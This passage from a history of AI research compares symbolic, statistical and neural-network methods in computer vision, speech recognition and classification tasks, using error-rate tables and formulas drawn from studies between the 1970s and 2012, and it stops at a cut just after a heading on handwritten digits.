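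They were partly wrong about recognition. They wrote, beside a magnified corner of a house, of "the futility of attempting to recognize objects directly from the pixel data". They were right that nobody could go from pixels to "house" in one step, and they argued for several levels of description in between. Deep networks also have intermediate levels, but training produces them, whereas people designed each level in VISIONS.

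McKeown and Harvey, who also wrote rule-based systems, criticised VISIONS for relying on facts such as "sky is blue". They called this a "rather shallow use of knowledge" and asked what would be left if the picture were converted to greyscale. They also remarked that this use of colour resembled statistical pattern recognition. VISIONS was a leading symbolic system, but it did use some statistics, proposing its first labels by comparing each patch with colour and texture values obtained from training.

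### Learning from examples takes over, 1990 to 2010

In the opening essay of *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, Seymour Papert described a field divided between rival accounts of intelligence. Allen Newell believed that all knowledge could be expressed as rules in a "production system", the kind of program SPAM was. The connectionists favored neural networks. Over the next twenty years, statistical methods took over most of computer vision, rather than either of these approaches.

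Face recognition shows the change clearly. McKeown and Harvey mention an early scheme in which a nose was whatever lay above the mouth, to the left of the right eye and to the right of the left eye. *Eigenfaces*, which Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland developed at MIT in 1991, needed no definition of a nose. The program treats each face picture as a long list of pixel values $x$ and calculates the average face $\mu$. It then finds the patterns $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ that account for most of the variation among the training faces. A new face becomes a short list of weights,

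$$w_i = u_i^{\top}(x-\mu),$$

and the program names the known person whose weights are closest. A few dozen numbers can replace many thousands of pixels. The patterns come from the data, and nobody has to say what they mean.

In Turk and Pentland's test on sixteen people, the method recognised about 96% of faces correctly when only the lighting changed, but 64% when head size changed. A face that shifts or changes size no longer lines up with the stored patterns. In 1996, Draper and colleagues noted that related methods had not yet been shown to recognise every class of object.

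Local features dealt with much of this difficulty. In the 1980s David Lowe had built a symbolic system that matched rigid three-dimensional models to lines in a photograph, and Draper and colleagues praised it as the start of the advances that gave them hope. In 1999 Lowe introduced SIFT, which finds distinctive points at several scales and needs neither a model of the object nor a division of the picture into regions. It measures size and direction relative to each point, so enlarging or rotating the picture changes the measurements little. It divides the area around each point into sixteen squares and records the strength of the edges in eight directions in each square, which gives 128 numbers. SIFT can still identify an object when some points are missing or wrong, whereas in VISIONS one badly drawn region could ruin every later step that depended on it.

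To turn hundreds of such descriptions into something a classifier could use, researchers from about 2003 borrowed a method from text search that judges a document by how often each word occurs and ignores the order. To make a *bag of visual words*, a program groups the patches from many training pictures into, say, 1,000 clusters and treats each cluster as a "word". It then counts how many patches in a new picture fall into each cluster and passes the 1,000 counts to a classifier such as a support vector machine. The method worked well even though it discards the position of every patch, so a face with its eyes below its mouth would give almost the same counts as a normal one. The Fisher vectors that finished behind AlexNet in 2012 were a refinement of this method.

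Shared test sets spread at the same time. Draper and colleagues complained that laboratories in the 1990s could hardly compare their algorithms, because every program seemed to have its own format for images, edges and lines. Caltech-101, released in the early 2000s, avoided this problem by specifying only the photographs and their correct categories. It contains about 9,000 photographs in 101 categories, and anyone could train a program on some of them and report its accuracy on the rest, however the program worked internally.

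Statistical vision could make large gains without neural networks, as one result on Caltech-101 shows. In 2006 Svetlana Lazebnik, Cordelia Schmid and Jean Ponce restored rough information about position by counting visual words separately in smaller and smaller squares of the picture. With thirty training pictures per category, this raised accuracy from about 41% to about 65%, which removed two fifths of the errors. AlexNet's error rate in 2012 was lower than the runner-up's by about the same proportion. This comparison overstates the earlier gain, because the 41% came from a plain version of the same method, not from the best competing method of the day.

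Caltech-101 was also rather easy. Most of its objects were large, centred and seen from similar angles, and in some categories even the average of all the pictures was recognisable. A method could score well on it and still fail on an ordinary snapshot. The PASCAL VOC challenge, held every year from 2005 to 2012, was more realistic because objects in its photographs could be small, partly hidden or off to one side. It began with four kinds of object and grew to twenty. In its detection task, a program had to draw a box around each object. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was more than half the total area covered by the two boxes.

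These rules made arguments about method easier to settle, because a schema for bicycles could have entered on the same terms as a support vector machine. But the leading entries learned from labelled pictures, and writing schemas for twenty categories of snapshot would have meant dealing with many more exceptions like the house without shutters.

### Whether part models kept symbolic AI alive

Symbolic ideas arguably survived inside the statistical systems. Engineers had built their knowledge of images into features such as SIFT, and some of the best detectors still described objects as arrangements of parts. On this view, neural networks did defeat symbolic ideas in 2012.

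The leading part-based detector on PASCAL VOC gives the reply its best support. Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues developed it from 2008 onwards, drawing on a proposal from the 1970s to represent an object as parts joined by springs. Their detector has one filter for the whole object and several for its parts. A filter is a grid of weights that gives a high value where the edges in the picture match it. In simplified form, the score of a possible object is

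$$S = \sum_{i=0}^{n} m_i(p_i) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i(p_i - p_0),$$

where $m_i(p_i)$ measures how well filter $i$ matches at position $p_i$, $p_0$ is the position of the whole object, and $d_i$ is a penalty that grows as part $i$ strays from its usual place. A bicycle with its wheels slightly out of place loses a few points but can still win. SPAM's rules about runways and taxiways expressed the same sort of knowledge, that certain things belong in certain places relative to one another.

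People decide that this detector will have parts and how many, but they don't specify what each part is. Training sets the filters and penalties from pictures in which only the whole object has a box around it. A learned part may correspond to a wheel, to half a wheel and some of the frame, or to nothing with a name. The detector also adds up evidence instead of drawing a chain of conclusions. Its design keeps the symbolic school's idea that objects have structure, but people no longer write down that structure for each object.

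Whether to call this symbolic is partly a matter of taste, and the name does not change the measured gap, which is the networks' margin over part models and Fisher vectors, not a larger margin over ACRONYM or SPAM.

### The missing comparison

The classic symbolic vision systems and modern neural networks do not appear to have been compared on a common test, so nobody can give the gap between them as a number. ACRONYM, VISIONS and SPAM predate shared test sets, and their published results are mostly worked examples. A result such as "most instances" of the known objects in a handful of road photographs cannot be converted into a top-5 error.

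One could try to close the gap by writing schemas for the ImageNet categories. At the VISIONS team's pace of twenty objects in six weeks, 1,000 categories would take one person a little over six years. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because it assumes that each new schema takes no more work than the last, whereas experience with SPAM suggests that rules interfere with one another as their number grows. In addition, many ImageNet categories are dog breeds, and it is much harder to write down what separates two kinds of terrier than what separates a road from a tree.

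Scene parsing, the pixel-by-pixel labelling in the paper that LeCun withdrew in 2012, comes closest to a shared task. One of the collections he and his colleagues used contains outdoor photographs with labels such as sky, tree, road, grass and building, which are nearly the same labels VISIONS used. A revived schema system could in principle run on it, but the published competitors were statistical models, so the networks' margin on that collection is again over statistical methods.

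There is also no reliable figure for how much vision gained from the earlier change, from rules to statistics. Some of the apparent progress came from choosing easier problems. The symbolic programs attempted whole scenes, while eigenfaces dealt with faces that had already been found and aligned, and Caltech-101 with single objects in the middle of the frame. That the symbolic programs look so limited now therefore doesn't show that this change was larger than the later one, to neural networks. Speech researchers can separate the two changes more easily, because they began to hold common tests while some of their programs still used hand-written knowledge.

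## Speech recognition, where both changes of method were measured

In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, began a five-year programme to build computers that understand spoken sentences, and set the criteria for success in advance. A program had to accept connected speech, with no pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences and, on a fast computer, respond within a few times the time taken to speak the sentence. The task could be narrow and the grammar "highly artificial". Computer vision had no comparable set of targets at the time.

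Speech recognition has error rates for both changes of method because of that programme and the shared collections of recordings that followed it. The change from statistics to neural networks was measured well. The deep networks of around 2011 made between 7% and 33% fewer errors than well-tuned statistical systems trained on the same data. The figures for the earlier change, from hand-written knowledge to statistics, are much less reliable because they come from small tests and the program that won in 1976 was only partly statistical.

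### Three programs from one university

Carnegie Mellon University built the two programs that did best in 1976, Hearsay-II and Harpy. Harpy's main idea came from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program.

Hearsay-II was the reasoning program. Its builders, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, describe a set of separate programs called *knowledge sources*, each with a condition that triggers it and an action that it then takes. One knows about syllables, another about grammar, and so on. They communicate only through a shared memory, the *blackboard*, where each posts its guesses with a rating of how credible they are. (The schemas of VISIONS, the photograph-reading program, used a shared memory of the same kind.) The task was to answer questions about a collection of computer science papers. For the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and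 Feldman?", the program goes roughly like this:

1. It cuts the sound into segments and gives each one possible phonetic labels.
2. It proposes syllables, and from these it proposes words. The proposals include only about 75% of the words actually spoken, and a correct word typically ranks fourth or fifth among some twenty rivals for the same stretch of sound.
3. It looks for short runs of words that fit both the grammar and the sound.
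4. It extends the best of these runs in either direction. The grammar predicts which words could come next, and another knowledge source checks each of them against the sound.
5. It stops when no partial phrase seems worth extending, and accepts the best complete one.

Along the way the program considered "are you regularly" and "are Reddy or" (Reddy is another author in the collection). At each moment, a scheduler chose the action that looked most promising. When the builders instead ran every possible action in turn, the share of sentences with at least one wrong word rose from 29% to 48%.

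Baker (1975), in *The DRAGON system*, used a single mathematical model, a Markov process, for every kind of knowledge instead of separate experts. Dragon combines sounds, pronunciations and grammar into one network of states, with a probability for each step from one state to the next. Every path through the network is one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. The program follows all the paths in parallel and picks the one that best fits the sound. This is slow but accurate, because the program never has to commit to a word halfway through the sentence.

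Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes how Harpy came out of a systematic comparison of Dragon with Hearsay-I, the forerunner of Hearsay-II. Lowerre kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. A compiler takes the hand-written grammar, replaces each word with a diagram of its possible pronunciations and applies rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Harpy works through the speech from left to right, adding up how well each path through the network matches the sound. It discards every path whose score falls too far behind the best path's, so it keeps more paths and runs more slowly when the scores are close. This method, called *beam search*, usually has to examine only about 3% of the network.

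### The results of 1976

The programme ended with tests of four systems. HWIM, from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, used cooperating knowledge sources, as Hearsay-II did. The fourth system came from the System Development Corporation (SDC). The "choices" column gives the average number of words the grammar allows next at any point, and the last column gives the number of instructions, in millions, needed to process each second of speech.

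| Program | Test sentences | Speakers | Vocabulary | Choices | Sentences misunderstood | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 1,011 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 1,097 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 1,000 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the goals. HWIM and the SDC program scored far worse, but they also had to handle a much harder language, which makes a large difference in speech recognition. In one experiment with Hearsay-II on a 250-word vocabulary, loosening the grammar raised the error from 5.9% to 20.6%.

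The fair comparison is between Harpy and Hearsay-II, which ran on the same task with the same grammar. Harpy's error rate of 5% was 44% lower than Hearsay-II's 9%, but that 9% was only two sentences out of 22, and with one more right Hearsay-II would have tied. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives Hearsay-II an error rate of 16% on a larger set of about 100 sentences. Reddy led the group that built both programs, so he had no obvious reason to make either look bad. It seems safe to say that Harpy was better, but these numbers would fit anything from a third to two thirds fewer errors.

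Erman and colleagues give three reasons for Harpy's lead, of which only the first concerns the method itself. First, Harpy was efficient enough to keep unpromising paths alive for longer, so it seldom discarded the right one. Second, it had better rules for the joins between words, which they call an accident of history because Hearsay-II could have used the same rules. Third, its builders had tuned it far more, partly because test runs took little computing time.

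It is also debatable whether Harpy's victory was a victory for statistics. People wrote its grammar, its pronunciations and its rules for word joins. It learned only the sound templates, from about 20 training sentences per speaker. Richard Sutton counts these years as a win for hidden Markov models, but Harpy had dropped the model's transition probabilities. Harpy does support his broader point about computation, because it won by searching more.

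Comparing Dragon with Hearsay-I gives a cleaner test of statistics against hand-written reasoning, at least in the design of the two programs. Reddy reports that over a range of tasks Hearsay-I got 69% of sentences wrong and Dragon 51%, a relative reduction of 26%. Dragon needed five to ten times as much computing. Reddy doesn't list the tasks behind each average, so they may not match exactly. He also thought that Hearsay-I's design would have been good enough to meet the 1971 goals with the knowledge of speech sounds available by 1976.

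### Hidden Markov models and Sphinx

Over the next decade, speech recognizers returned to using probabilities. Baker, Frederick Jelinek and others at IBM had been developing statistical recognition since the early 1970s, and by the late 1980s the hidden Markov model was the standard method.

To see how it works, take the word "seven". It has five speech sounds, and the model usually gives each sound three states, for its beginning, middle and end, which makes fifteen states in a row. The recording arrives as a series of *frames*, short lists of measurements taken about every hundredth of a second. At each frame the model either stays in its current state or moves on to the next. If a speaker draws out the "s", the model simply stays longer in the states for "s". The states are "hidden" because the recording doesn't show which state produced which frame. For frames $x_1,\ldots,x_T$ and states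 $s_1,\ldots,s_T$, the model's probability is

$$P(x_{1:T}, s_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\; p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

The first factor is the probability of staying in a state or moving on. The second is the *acoustic model*, which gives how likely a given state is to produce a given sound. The recogniser also needs a *language model*, which gives the probability $P(W)$ of a string of words $W$ before any sound is heard. The recogniser then searches for the words that maximise $P(x_{1:T} \mid W)\,P(W)$.

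For the acoustic model, most systems came to use a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of bell curves in many dimensions:

$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_{m} c_{sm}\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_{sm}, \Sigma_{sm}).$$

Each bell curve has a centre $\mu_{sm}$, a spread $\Sigma_{sm}$ and a weight $c_{sm}$, so one state can cover several ways of making the same sound. Earlier models rounded each frame to the nearest entry in a fixed list of sounds. Juang, Rabiner and colleagues (1985) compared the two methods on the ten digits. Gaussian mixtures had a significantly lower error rate than rounding, and were at least comparable to the best recognisers that matched a word against stored examples.

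Fitting the curves during training requires knowing which frames belong to which state, but that in turn depends on the curves. The *expectation-maximisation* algorithm starts with rough curves, works out how probable each assignment is, refits the curves and repeats, so experts don't have to label anything except the words.

Kai-Fu Lee built Sphinx at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, with Reddy as his adviser. It used hidden Markov models and the older method of rounding each sound to the nearest in a fixed set, and was tested on a 997-word task about naval ships. Unlike Harpy, it needed no training sentences from the person speaking. It got 96% of words right with a grammar that left the equivalent of 20 equally likely choices for the next word, 94% with 60 choices, and 71% with no grammar.

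Nobody seems to have run Sphinx and Harpy on the same recordings. Harpy's word error rate was 3% on its own 1,011-word task, against 4% for Sphinx, but Harpy, unlike Sphinx, had already been tuned to its test speakers. When Harpy used the same templates for everybody, it got 7% of words wrong on strings of digits, a vocabulary of ten. Sphinx made about as many mistakes on a vocabulary a hundred times larger. So between 1976 and 1988 the headline error rate hardly changed, while the task became much harder.

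### Neural networks that almost replaced the mixtures

In 1989 Alexander Waibel and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a test in which a neural network beat hidden Markov models. Their *time-delay network*, which is closely related to the convolutional network, looks at a few neighbouring frames at a time and applies the same learned weights at every moment, so it recognises a sound whether it comes early or late. They tested it on telling apart "b", "d" and "g" in Japanese words from three speakers, with a separate network for each speaker. The networks got 98.5% of 1,946 test sounds right, and the best of the hidden Markov models got 93.7%. The error rate was therefore 1.5% instead of 6.3%, a reduction of 76%.

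No later comparison in speech comes close to that figure, and there are two reasons not to rely on it. The competing models were of the rounded kind, which Juang and colleagues had already improved on four years earlier. The task was also only to pick one of three consonants after a person had marked where the consonant was, which leaves out most of what makes speech recognition hard.

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan found a way to use networks in full recognition. They kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. The network takes several frames as its input and gives a probability for each state, $P(s \mid x)$. The hidden Markov model needs the probability the other way round, $p(x \mid s)$, but Bayes' rule connects the two:

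$$\frac{p(x \mid s)}{p(x)} = \frac{P(s \mid x)}{P(s)}.$$

So one divides the network's output by how common the state is in the training data. The term $p(x)$ is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which words the search selects. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to silence, which fills 30% of all frames, and 0.1 to a state of "n", which fills 1%. Dividing gives 2 for silence and 10 for "n", so the sound counts as better evidence for "n". The pronunciations, language model and search can all stay the same, which makes these *hybrids* unusually good for measuring what a network contributes.

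In 1994, Morgan, Bourlard and colleagues reported that adding such a network improved one of the best hidden Markov systems on the naval task, but the field didn't switch. According to Yu, Seide and Li (2012), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, the early hybrids were limited by having only one or two hidden layers and by outputs that stood for whole speech sounds. Gaussian systems had separate states for, say, a "t" after "s" and a "t" after "n", which gave them thousands of states, and researchers long assumed that no network could tell so many apart. According to Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, the networks' main practical use in those years was to supply extra features to the Gaussian mixtures.

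### The deep networks of 2009 to 2012

Hinton and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, argue that Gaussian mixtures use their parameters inefficiently. With the right kind of formula, a few numbers can describe points close to the surface of a sphere, but covering those points with simple bell curves takes a very large number of curves. Mixtures also cope badly with many neighbouring frames at once, because the frames resemble one another and the usual mixture assumes that measurements vary independently.

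The first successes came on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences in which the program has to name each speech sound. The 2009 result that the Turing laureates later called only slightly better than the previous best was on this kind of task. In the results that Hinton and colleagues collected, an ordinary hidden Markov model had an error rate of 27.3% and the best deep network had 20.5%, which is 25% fewer errors. But a carefully trained Gaussian system had 21.7%, so the best deep network made only about 6% fewer errors than the best alternative. Deep networks that used the same sort of input features as the Gaussian system did slightly worse than it, with 22.1%.

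Larger tests followed. The table below gives *word error rates* (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken), except for Bing, where it gives the share of sentences with a mistake. The error rates come from Hinton and colleagues, and the reductions are calculated from those rates.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Deep network | Gaussian, same data | Reduction | Gaussian, more data | Reduction |
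|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, test 1 | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 32% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) | 1% |
| Switchboard, test 2 | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 32% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) | 6% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | 7% | | |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | 16% | | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3% | | | 16.0% (far more than 5,870 hours) | 23% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | 9% | | |

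The neural network had a lower error rate in every comparison. With Switchboard counted once, the median of the five error reductions is 16%, a solid gain but well below the well-known one-third reduction on Switchboard.

The size of the networks' lead seems to have depended on how refined the Gaussian systems were. The networks gained most on Switchboard, Bing and Google voice input, where the Gaussian systems treated all speakers alike. They gained least on broadcast news and YouTube, where the Gaussian systems also adjusted to each speaker's voice. The networks received the adjusted features too, so the comparison was fair. But the tasks differed in other ways, such as the size of the networks, and five tasks are not much evidence for a general rule.

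IBM's broadcast news experiments also show, within one laboratory, that the gain from a neural network shrank as the systems were refined. After each stage of refinement, IBM compared a Gaussian system that used features from a deep network with an ordinary Gaussian system. At the first stage, the error rates were 20.6% with the network's features and 24.8% without them, a reduction of 17%. After three more rounds of standard tuning on both systems, the rates were 17.5% and 18.8%, a reduction of 7%, so the tuning had already provided part of the improvement the network could add. With 430 hours of training speech instead of 50, the final reduction was only 3%. Combining the two kinds of system gave better results than either alone, which suggests that they made somewhat different mistakes.

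The networks also depended on the Gaussian systems they were replacing, which supplied the state labels for each frame of training data. In the Bing experiments, a more accurate Gaussian system produced better labels, which led to a more accurate network.

### Switchboard in detail

In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu published a neural network result on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations full of hesitations and half-finished sentences. It probably did more than any other result to convince speech researchers of the value of neural networks. The network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and chose among 9,304 states. It used the same 309 hours of speech and the same language model as the system it was compared with.

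Hinton and colleagues reproduce the steps that led from one error rate to the other on the first test set:

| Acoustic model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 29.4% |
| The same, with five neighbouring frames on each side | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 19.6% |
| The same, after improving the training labels | 18.6% |
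| The same, after removing small weights | 18.5% |

A network with one hidden layer and no neighbouring frames did worse than the mixtures. Adding neighbouring frames put it 6% ahead. Adding layers while keeping the network at about 45 million weights brought most of the remaining gain. Hinton and colleagues say that in the early 1990s neither the hardware nor the learning methods were adequate for training deep networks on large amounts of speech.

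They also found that their own new training method, *pretraining*, explains less of the gain than is popularly thought. Pretraining first teaches each layer to model the sounds without labels. It had set off the revival of deep networks in speech, but on Switchboard it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. Choosing the random starting weights carefully gave much of the same improvement.

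The last comparison in the Switchboard rows is the least favorable to the network. Microsoft's best Gaussian system was trained on 2,000 hours of speech, over six times as much as the network. It also adapted to each speaker and processed every recording in several passes, while the network used a single pass and did not adapt to speakers. Against this system, the network's lead falls from 32% to 1% on the first test set and 6% on the second. Yu and colleagues also report a third test set, omitted from the comparison in Hinton and colleagues, on which the Gaussian system had an error rate of 25.2% and the network 27.5%.

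This result can be read in two ways. In 2011, someone with 2,000 hours of speech and time for a more complex procedure could get transcripts about as accurate without a neural network. But the network reached the same level with a sixth of the data and a much simpler procedure, and its builders could add more data and speaker adaptation later. The second reading has held up better. However, the systems in this row differ in data, passes and adaptation all at once, so the row can't show how much each of these was worth to the older system, and it doesn't include a network trained on 2,000 hours.

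Training the networks on more data was also difficult. Gaussian mixtures were easy to train on a large cluster of computers, but networks were not. Hinton and colleagues call this the networks' biggest disadvantage, and report that training was still slow even after graphics chips made it ten to a hundred times faster.

### Which step was larger

The people closest to the work disagree about which advance in speech recognition was the largest. In his talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) put the error reduction from deep networks on Switchboard at over 40% by then, and called it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology". Hinton and colleagues had written in 2012 that the biggest single advance was the use of expectation-maximisation to train hidden Markov models, nearly four decades before. Their opinion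 carries some extra weight because they were promoting deep networks but credited an older method. Neither side gives a figure for the earlier advance to compare with the later one.

The available figures suggest that the first change, from hand-written knowledge to statistics, reduced errors at least as much as the change to neural networks did at the start. Dragon made 26% fewer errors than Hearsay-I, and Harpy made perhaps half as many as Hearsay-II, while the middle figure for deep networks was a 16% reduction. This weakly supports the view that networks brought a moderate gain over their statistical rivals, because one of the early comparisons rests on two misheard sentences. The first change also made new tasks possible. Nobody could have run Hearsay-II on Switchboard, whose speakers follow no grammar that a person could write down, so the full gain from hand-written knowledge to statistics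 has not been measured.

The networks kept improving quickly after 2011. On the second Switchboard test set, their error rate fell from 16.1% to 8.0% by 2015. This was a larger relative gain than the original switch to networks had brought, and it came from several sources, including new kinds of network, networks for the language model and the 2,000 hours of speech. As of October 2026, mainstream speech recognition relies almost entirely on neural networks. Since 2016, they have been level on this test set with professional transcribers, who get about 5.9% of the words wrong.

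## Tests on text, digits, objects, faces and roads before 2012

Researchers had been comparing neural networks with other learning methods on tasks other than speech since the late 1980s, and the results varied far more than in speech. Networks roughly tied with decision trees on medical records and chess positions. On handwritten digits, networks and support vector machines alternated in the lead for years. A faster method overtook networks at finding faces, but on German traffic signs networks made 86% fewer mistakes than the best entry that didn't use a neural network.

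### Decision trees on tables of facts

The symbolic side's usual entry was ID3, Ross Quinlan's program for building a decision tree from examples. At each point in the tree, ID3 picks the question whose answer leaves the least uncertainty about the category. If question $A$ has $V$ possible answers, and $k_{ji}$ of the $S_i$ examples with answer $i$ belong to category $j$, the remaining uncertainty is

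$$E(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{V}\frac{S_i}{S}\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{k_{ji}}{S_i}\log_2\frac{k_{ji}}{S_i}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of examples and $N$ the number of categories. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, a question that separates them perfectly leaves 0, and one that leaves both groups evenly mixed leaves 1. The program then repeats the procedure within each group. Nobody writes the rules in such a tree by hand, so these tests say nothing about hand-written knowledge.

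*An Experimental Comparison of Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Algorithms* (Mooney, Shavlik and colleagues, 1989) found that ID3, a perceptron and a network trained by backpropagation were about equally accurate on new examples. The error rates below are based on the accuracies reported in the fuller version of the work, *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms* (Shavlik, Mooney and Towell, 1991).

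| Task | ID3 | Perceptron | Backpropagation | Change in errors, ID3 to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 11.0% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 46% fewer |
| Chess endgames | 3.0% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 23% more |
| Hearing disorders | 24.5% | 26.5% | 22.3% | 9% fewer |
| Heart disease | 28.8% | 39.5% | 19.4% | 33% fewer |
| Pronouncing English | 35.2% | 50.8% | 37.0% | 5% more |

The median reduction in errors was 9%, and only the soybean and heart disease differences were statistically significant. The test sets were small. The 33% reduction on heart disease means about 19 mistakes instead of 28 among a hundred patients, though these counts are averages over ten ways of dividing the data. On soybeans, the network's hidden layer contributed little, since the perceptron, which has none, did nearly as well.

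Heart disease was the only task that used measured quantities as well as yes-or-no facts. ID3 has to split a measurement at some threshold, whereas a network can use the number itself. Shavlik and colleagues suspected that this explained the network's lead, but the other studies they reviewed gave conflicting evidence. They also cite a test on 106 stretches of DNA in which the network had an error rate of 8% and ID3 had one of 18%. Part of that task is to detect when enough of several signs are present, regardless of which ones. A weighted sum with a threshold can express "at least five of these ten" directly, but a decision tree needs a great many branches because there are 252 ways to choose five things from ten.

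Any gain from the network came with much longer training. Excluding the full pronunciation task, backpropagation typically took 15,100 seconds to train, about 150 times as long as ID3, which took 98 seconds.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Pattern Recognition, Neural Nets, and Machine Learning Classification* (1989), Weiss and Kapouleas found that programs that learn rules or trees "clearly performed best" on four small problems with few features. Their rule learner beat backpropagation on three of the four, but never by more than a few percentage points, and an ordinary tree program did better than backpropagation on two and worse on two. *Classification results*, an online list of published scores, gives the rule learner 89.6% accuracy on one problem and backpropagation 85.8%. These scores appear to come from records of 106 patients with suspected appendicitis, in which case the rules misjudged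 11 patients and the network 15.

### Pronouncing English, and a change to the trees

Sejnowski and Rosenberg's NETtalk system of 1987 made learning to pronounce written words something of a showpiece for neural networks. In *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping*, Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri (1995) repeated the task with both methods and tried to find out why the network did better.

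The program takes the letters of a word one at a time, each with the three letters on either side. For each letter it predicts 26 yes-or-no features of the sound and its stress, such as whether the sound is nasal. ID3 grows a separate tree for each feature. The network predicts all 26 together, with values between 0 and 1. A final step, *decoding*, chooses from 324 legal combinations of sound and stress the one whose code is nearest to the 26 predictions.

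After both were trained on 1,000 words, ID3 mispronounced 34.4% of the letters in 1,000 new words and the network mispronounced 29.4%, or 15% fewer. The network also mispronounced fewer letters than ID3 with smaller training sets, down to 50 words.

Dietterich and colleagues tested three explanations for the network's advantage over ID3. The first was that ID3 fitted accidents in its training words, but none of three standard ways of simplifying its trees helped. The second was that the network gained from using the same hidden units for all 26 questions. To test this, they trained a separate network for each question, which worked only with 50 training words. The separate networks got more letters wrong than the shared network, but their mistakes also resembled ID3's less, so sharing could not explain the difference between the two methods.

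The remaining explanation for the network's lead was statistical. A decision tree outputs only yes or no, while a network's outputs, such as 0.55 and 0.95, carry different degrees of confidence into the decoding step. When the experimenters rounded the network's outputs to 0 or 1, its error rate on letters rose from 29.4% to 32.3%, which removed over half of its lead.

They then changed the decoding, for both methods, to make use of simple counts. In *observed decoding*, the program considers only combinations of sound and stress that occurred in the training words, and breaks ties in favour of the commonest. In *block decoding*, it looks for common sequences of letters and chooses among the pronunciations that each sequence had in training. "ATION", for example, occurred 26 times and had the same pronunciation in 22 of them. (The best setting turned out to use sequences of only one or two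 letters.)

| Decoding | ID3, letters wrong | Network, letters wrong | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All legal combinations | 34.4% | 29.4% | 15% |
| Observed combinations | 29.9% | 28.5% | 5% |
| Blocks of letters | 26.7% | 26.3% | 1.5% |

With blocks, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. The trees had to be given a table of frequencies that the network had mostly learned in training. Dietterich and colleagues caution, however, that any new source of information would probably help the weaker method more. ID3 may also be slightly ahead on pronunciation in the table of five tasks because that experiment used observed decoding, which let each program choose only among combinations that had occurred in training.

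More engineering widened the trees' apparent advantage. With a 15-letter window, a better code for the sounds and some extra features, ID3 got only 15.9% of letters wrong after the same 1,000 training words. This shows that engineering could make a much bigger difference than the original 15% gap. Nobody gave the network these improvements, because training it would have taken too much computing, so the trees were not necessarily the better method. In a related experiment, human judges preferred the improved trees to the hand-written pronunciation rules in DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesiser, so learning brought a clear gain over written rules without a neural network.

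### StatLog and simpler statistical methods

A tree may be the wrong opponent for a network when the input comes from an image. The European project StatLog, which reported in 1994, tested about 20 symbolic, neural and statistical algorithms on more than 20 data sets, according to UC Irvine ML Repository's *Meta-data*. These are the error rates on four of its image tasks:

| Task | Best tree | Backpropagation | Best statistical method |
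|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 40 features | 16.2% | 4.9% | 2.0% (nearest neighbour) |
| Printed letters | 12.4% | 32.7% | 6.4% (kernel density) |
| Vehicle outlines | 23.5% | 20.7% | 15.0% (quadratic discriminant) |
| Land use from satellite images | 13.8% | 13.9% | 9.4% (nearest neighbour) |

The winning methods were old and simple. *Nearest neighbour* stores the training examples and gives a new example the label of the stored ones most like it. *Kernel density* estimates how densely each category's examples cluster around the new one. A *quadratic discriminant* fits a single multidimensional bell curve to each category.

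The digit results show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The network made 70% fewer mistakes than the best tree, but about two and a half times as many as nearest neighbour. It got some 440 of the 9,000 test digits wrong, compared with 180 for nearest neighbour.

But some of StatLog's networks were poor. The letter network got 32.3% of its own training examples wrong even after more than three days of training, so it had not learned the task well. On another version of the digits, the project's organisers suspected that backpropagation had become stuck or run out of time, and wrote that it should have done better. In a separate study of the same digits, using all 256 pixels, a network had 1.91% errors and a mixture of linear and quadratic terms had 2.24%. Some of StatLog's other networks also did well. One that stores typical examples, and so works rather like nearest neighbour,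 had 2.6% errors on the digits and 7.9% on the letters.

*Statlog Datasets*, a later compilation of the results, warns that many of them are single numbers with no measure of how much they would vary between runs, so small differences in rank mean little. Most of the gaps between backpropagation and the winning methods are too large for this variation to matter. The most likely explanation for these gaps is that backpropagation was hard to use well in 1994.

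### Sixty thousand handwritten digits

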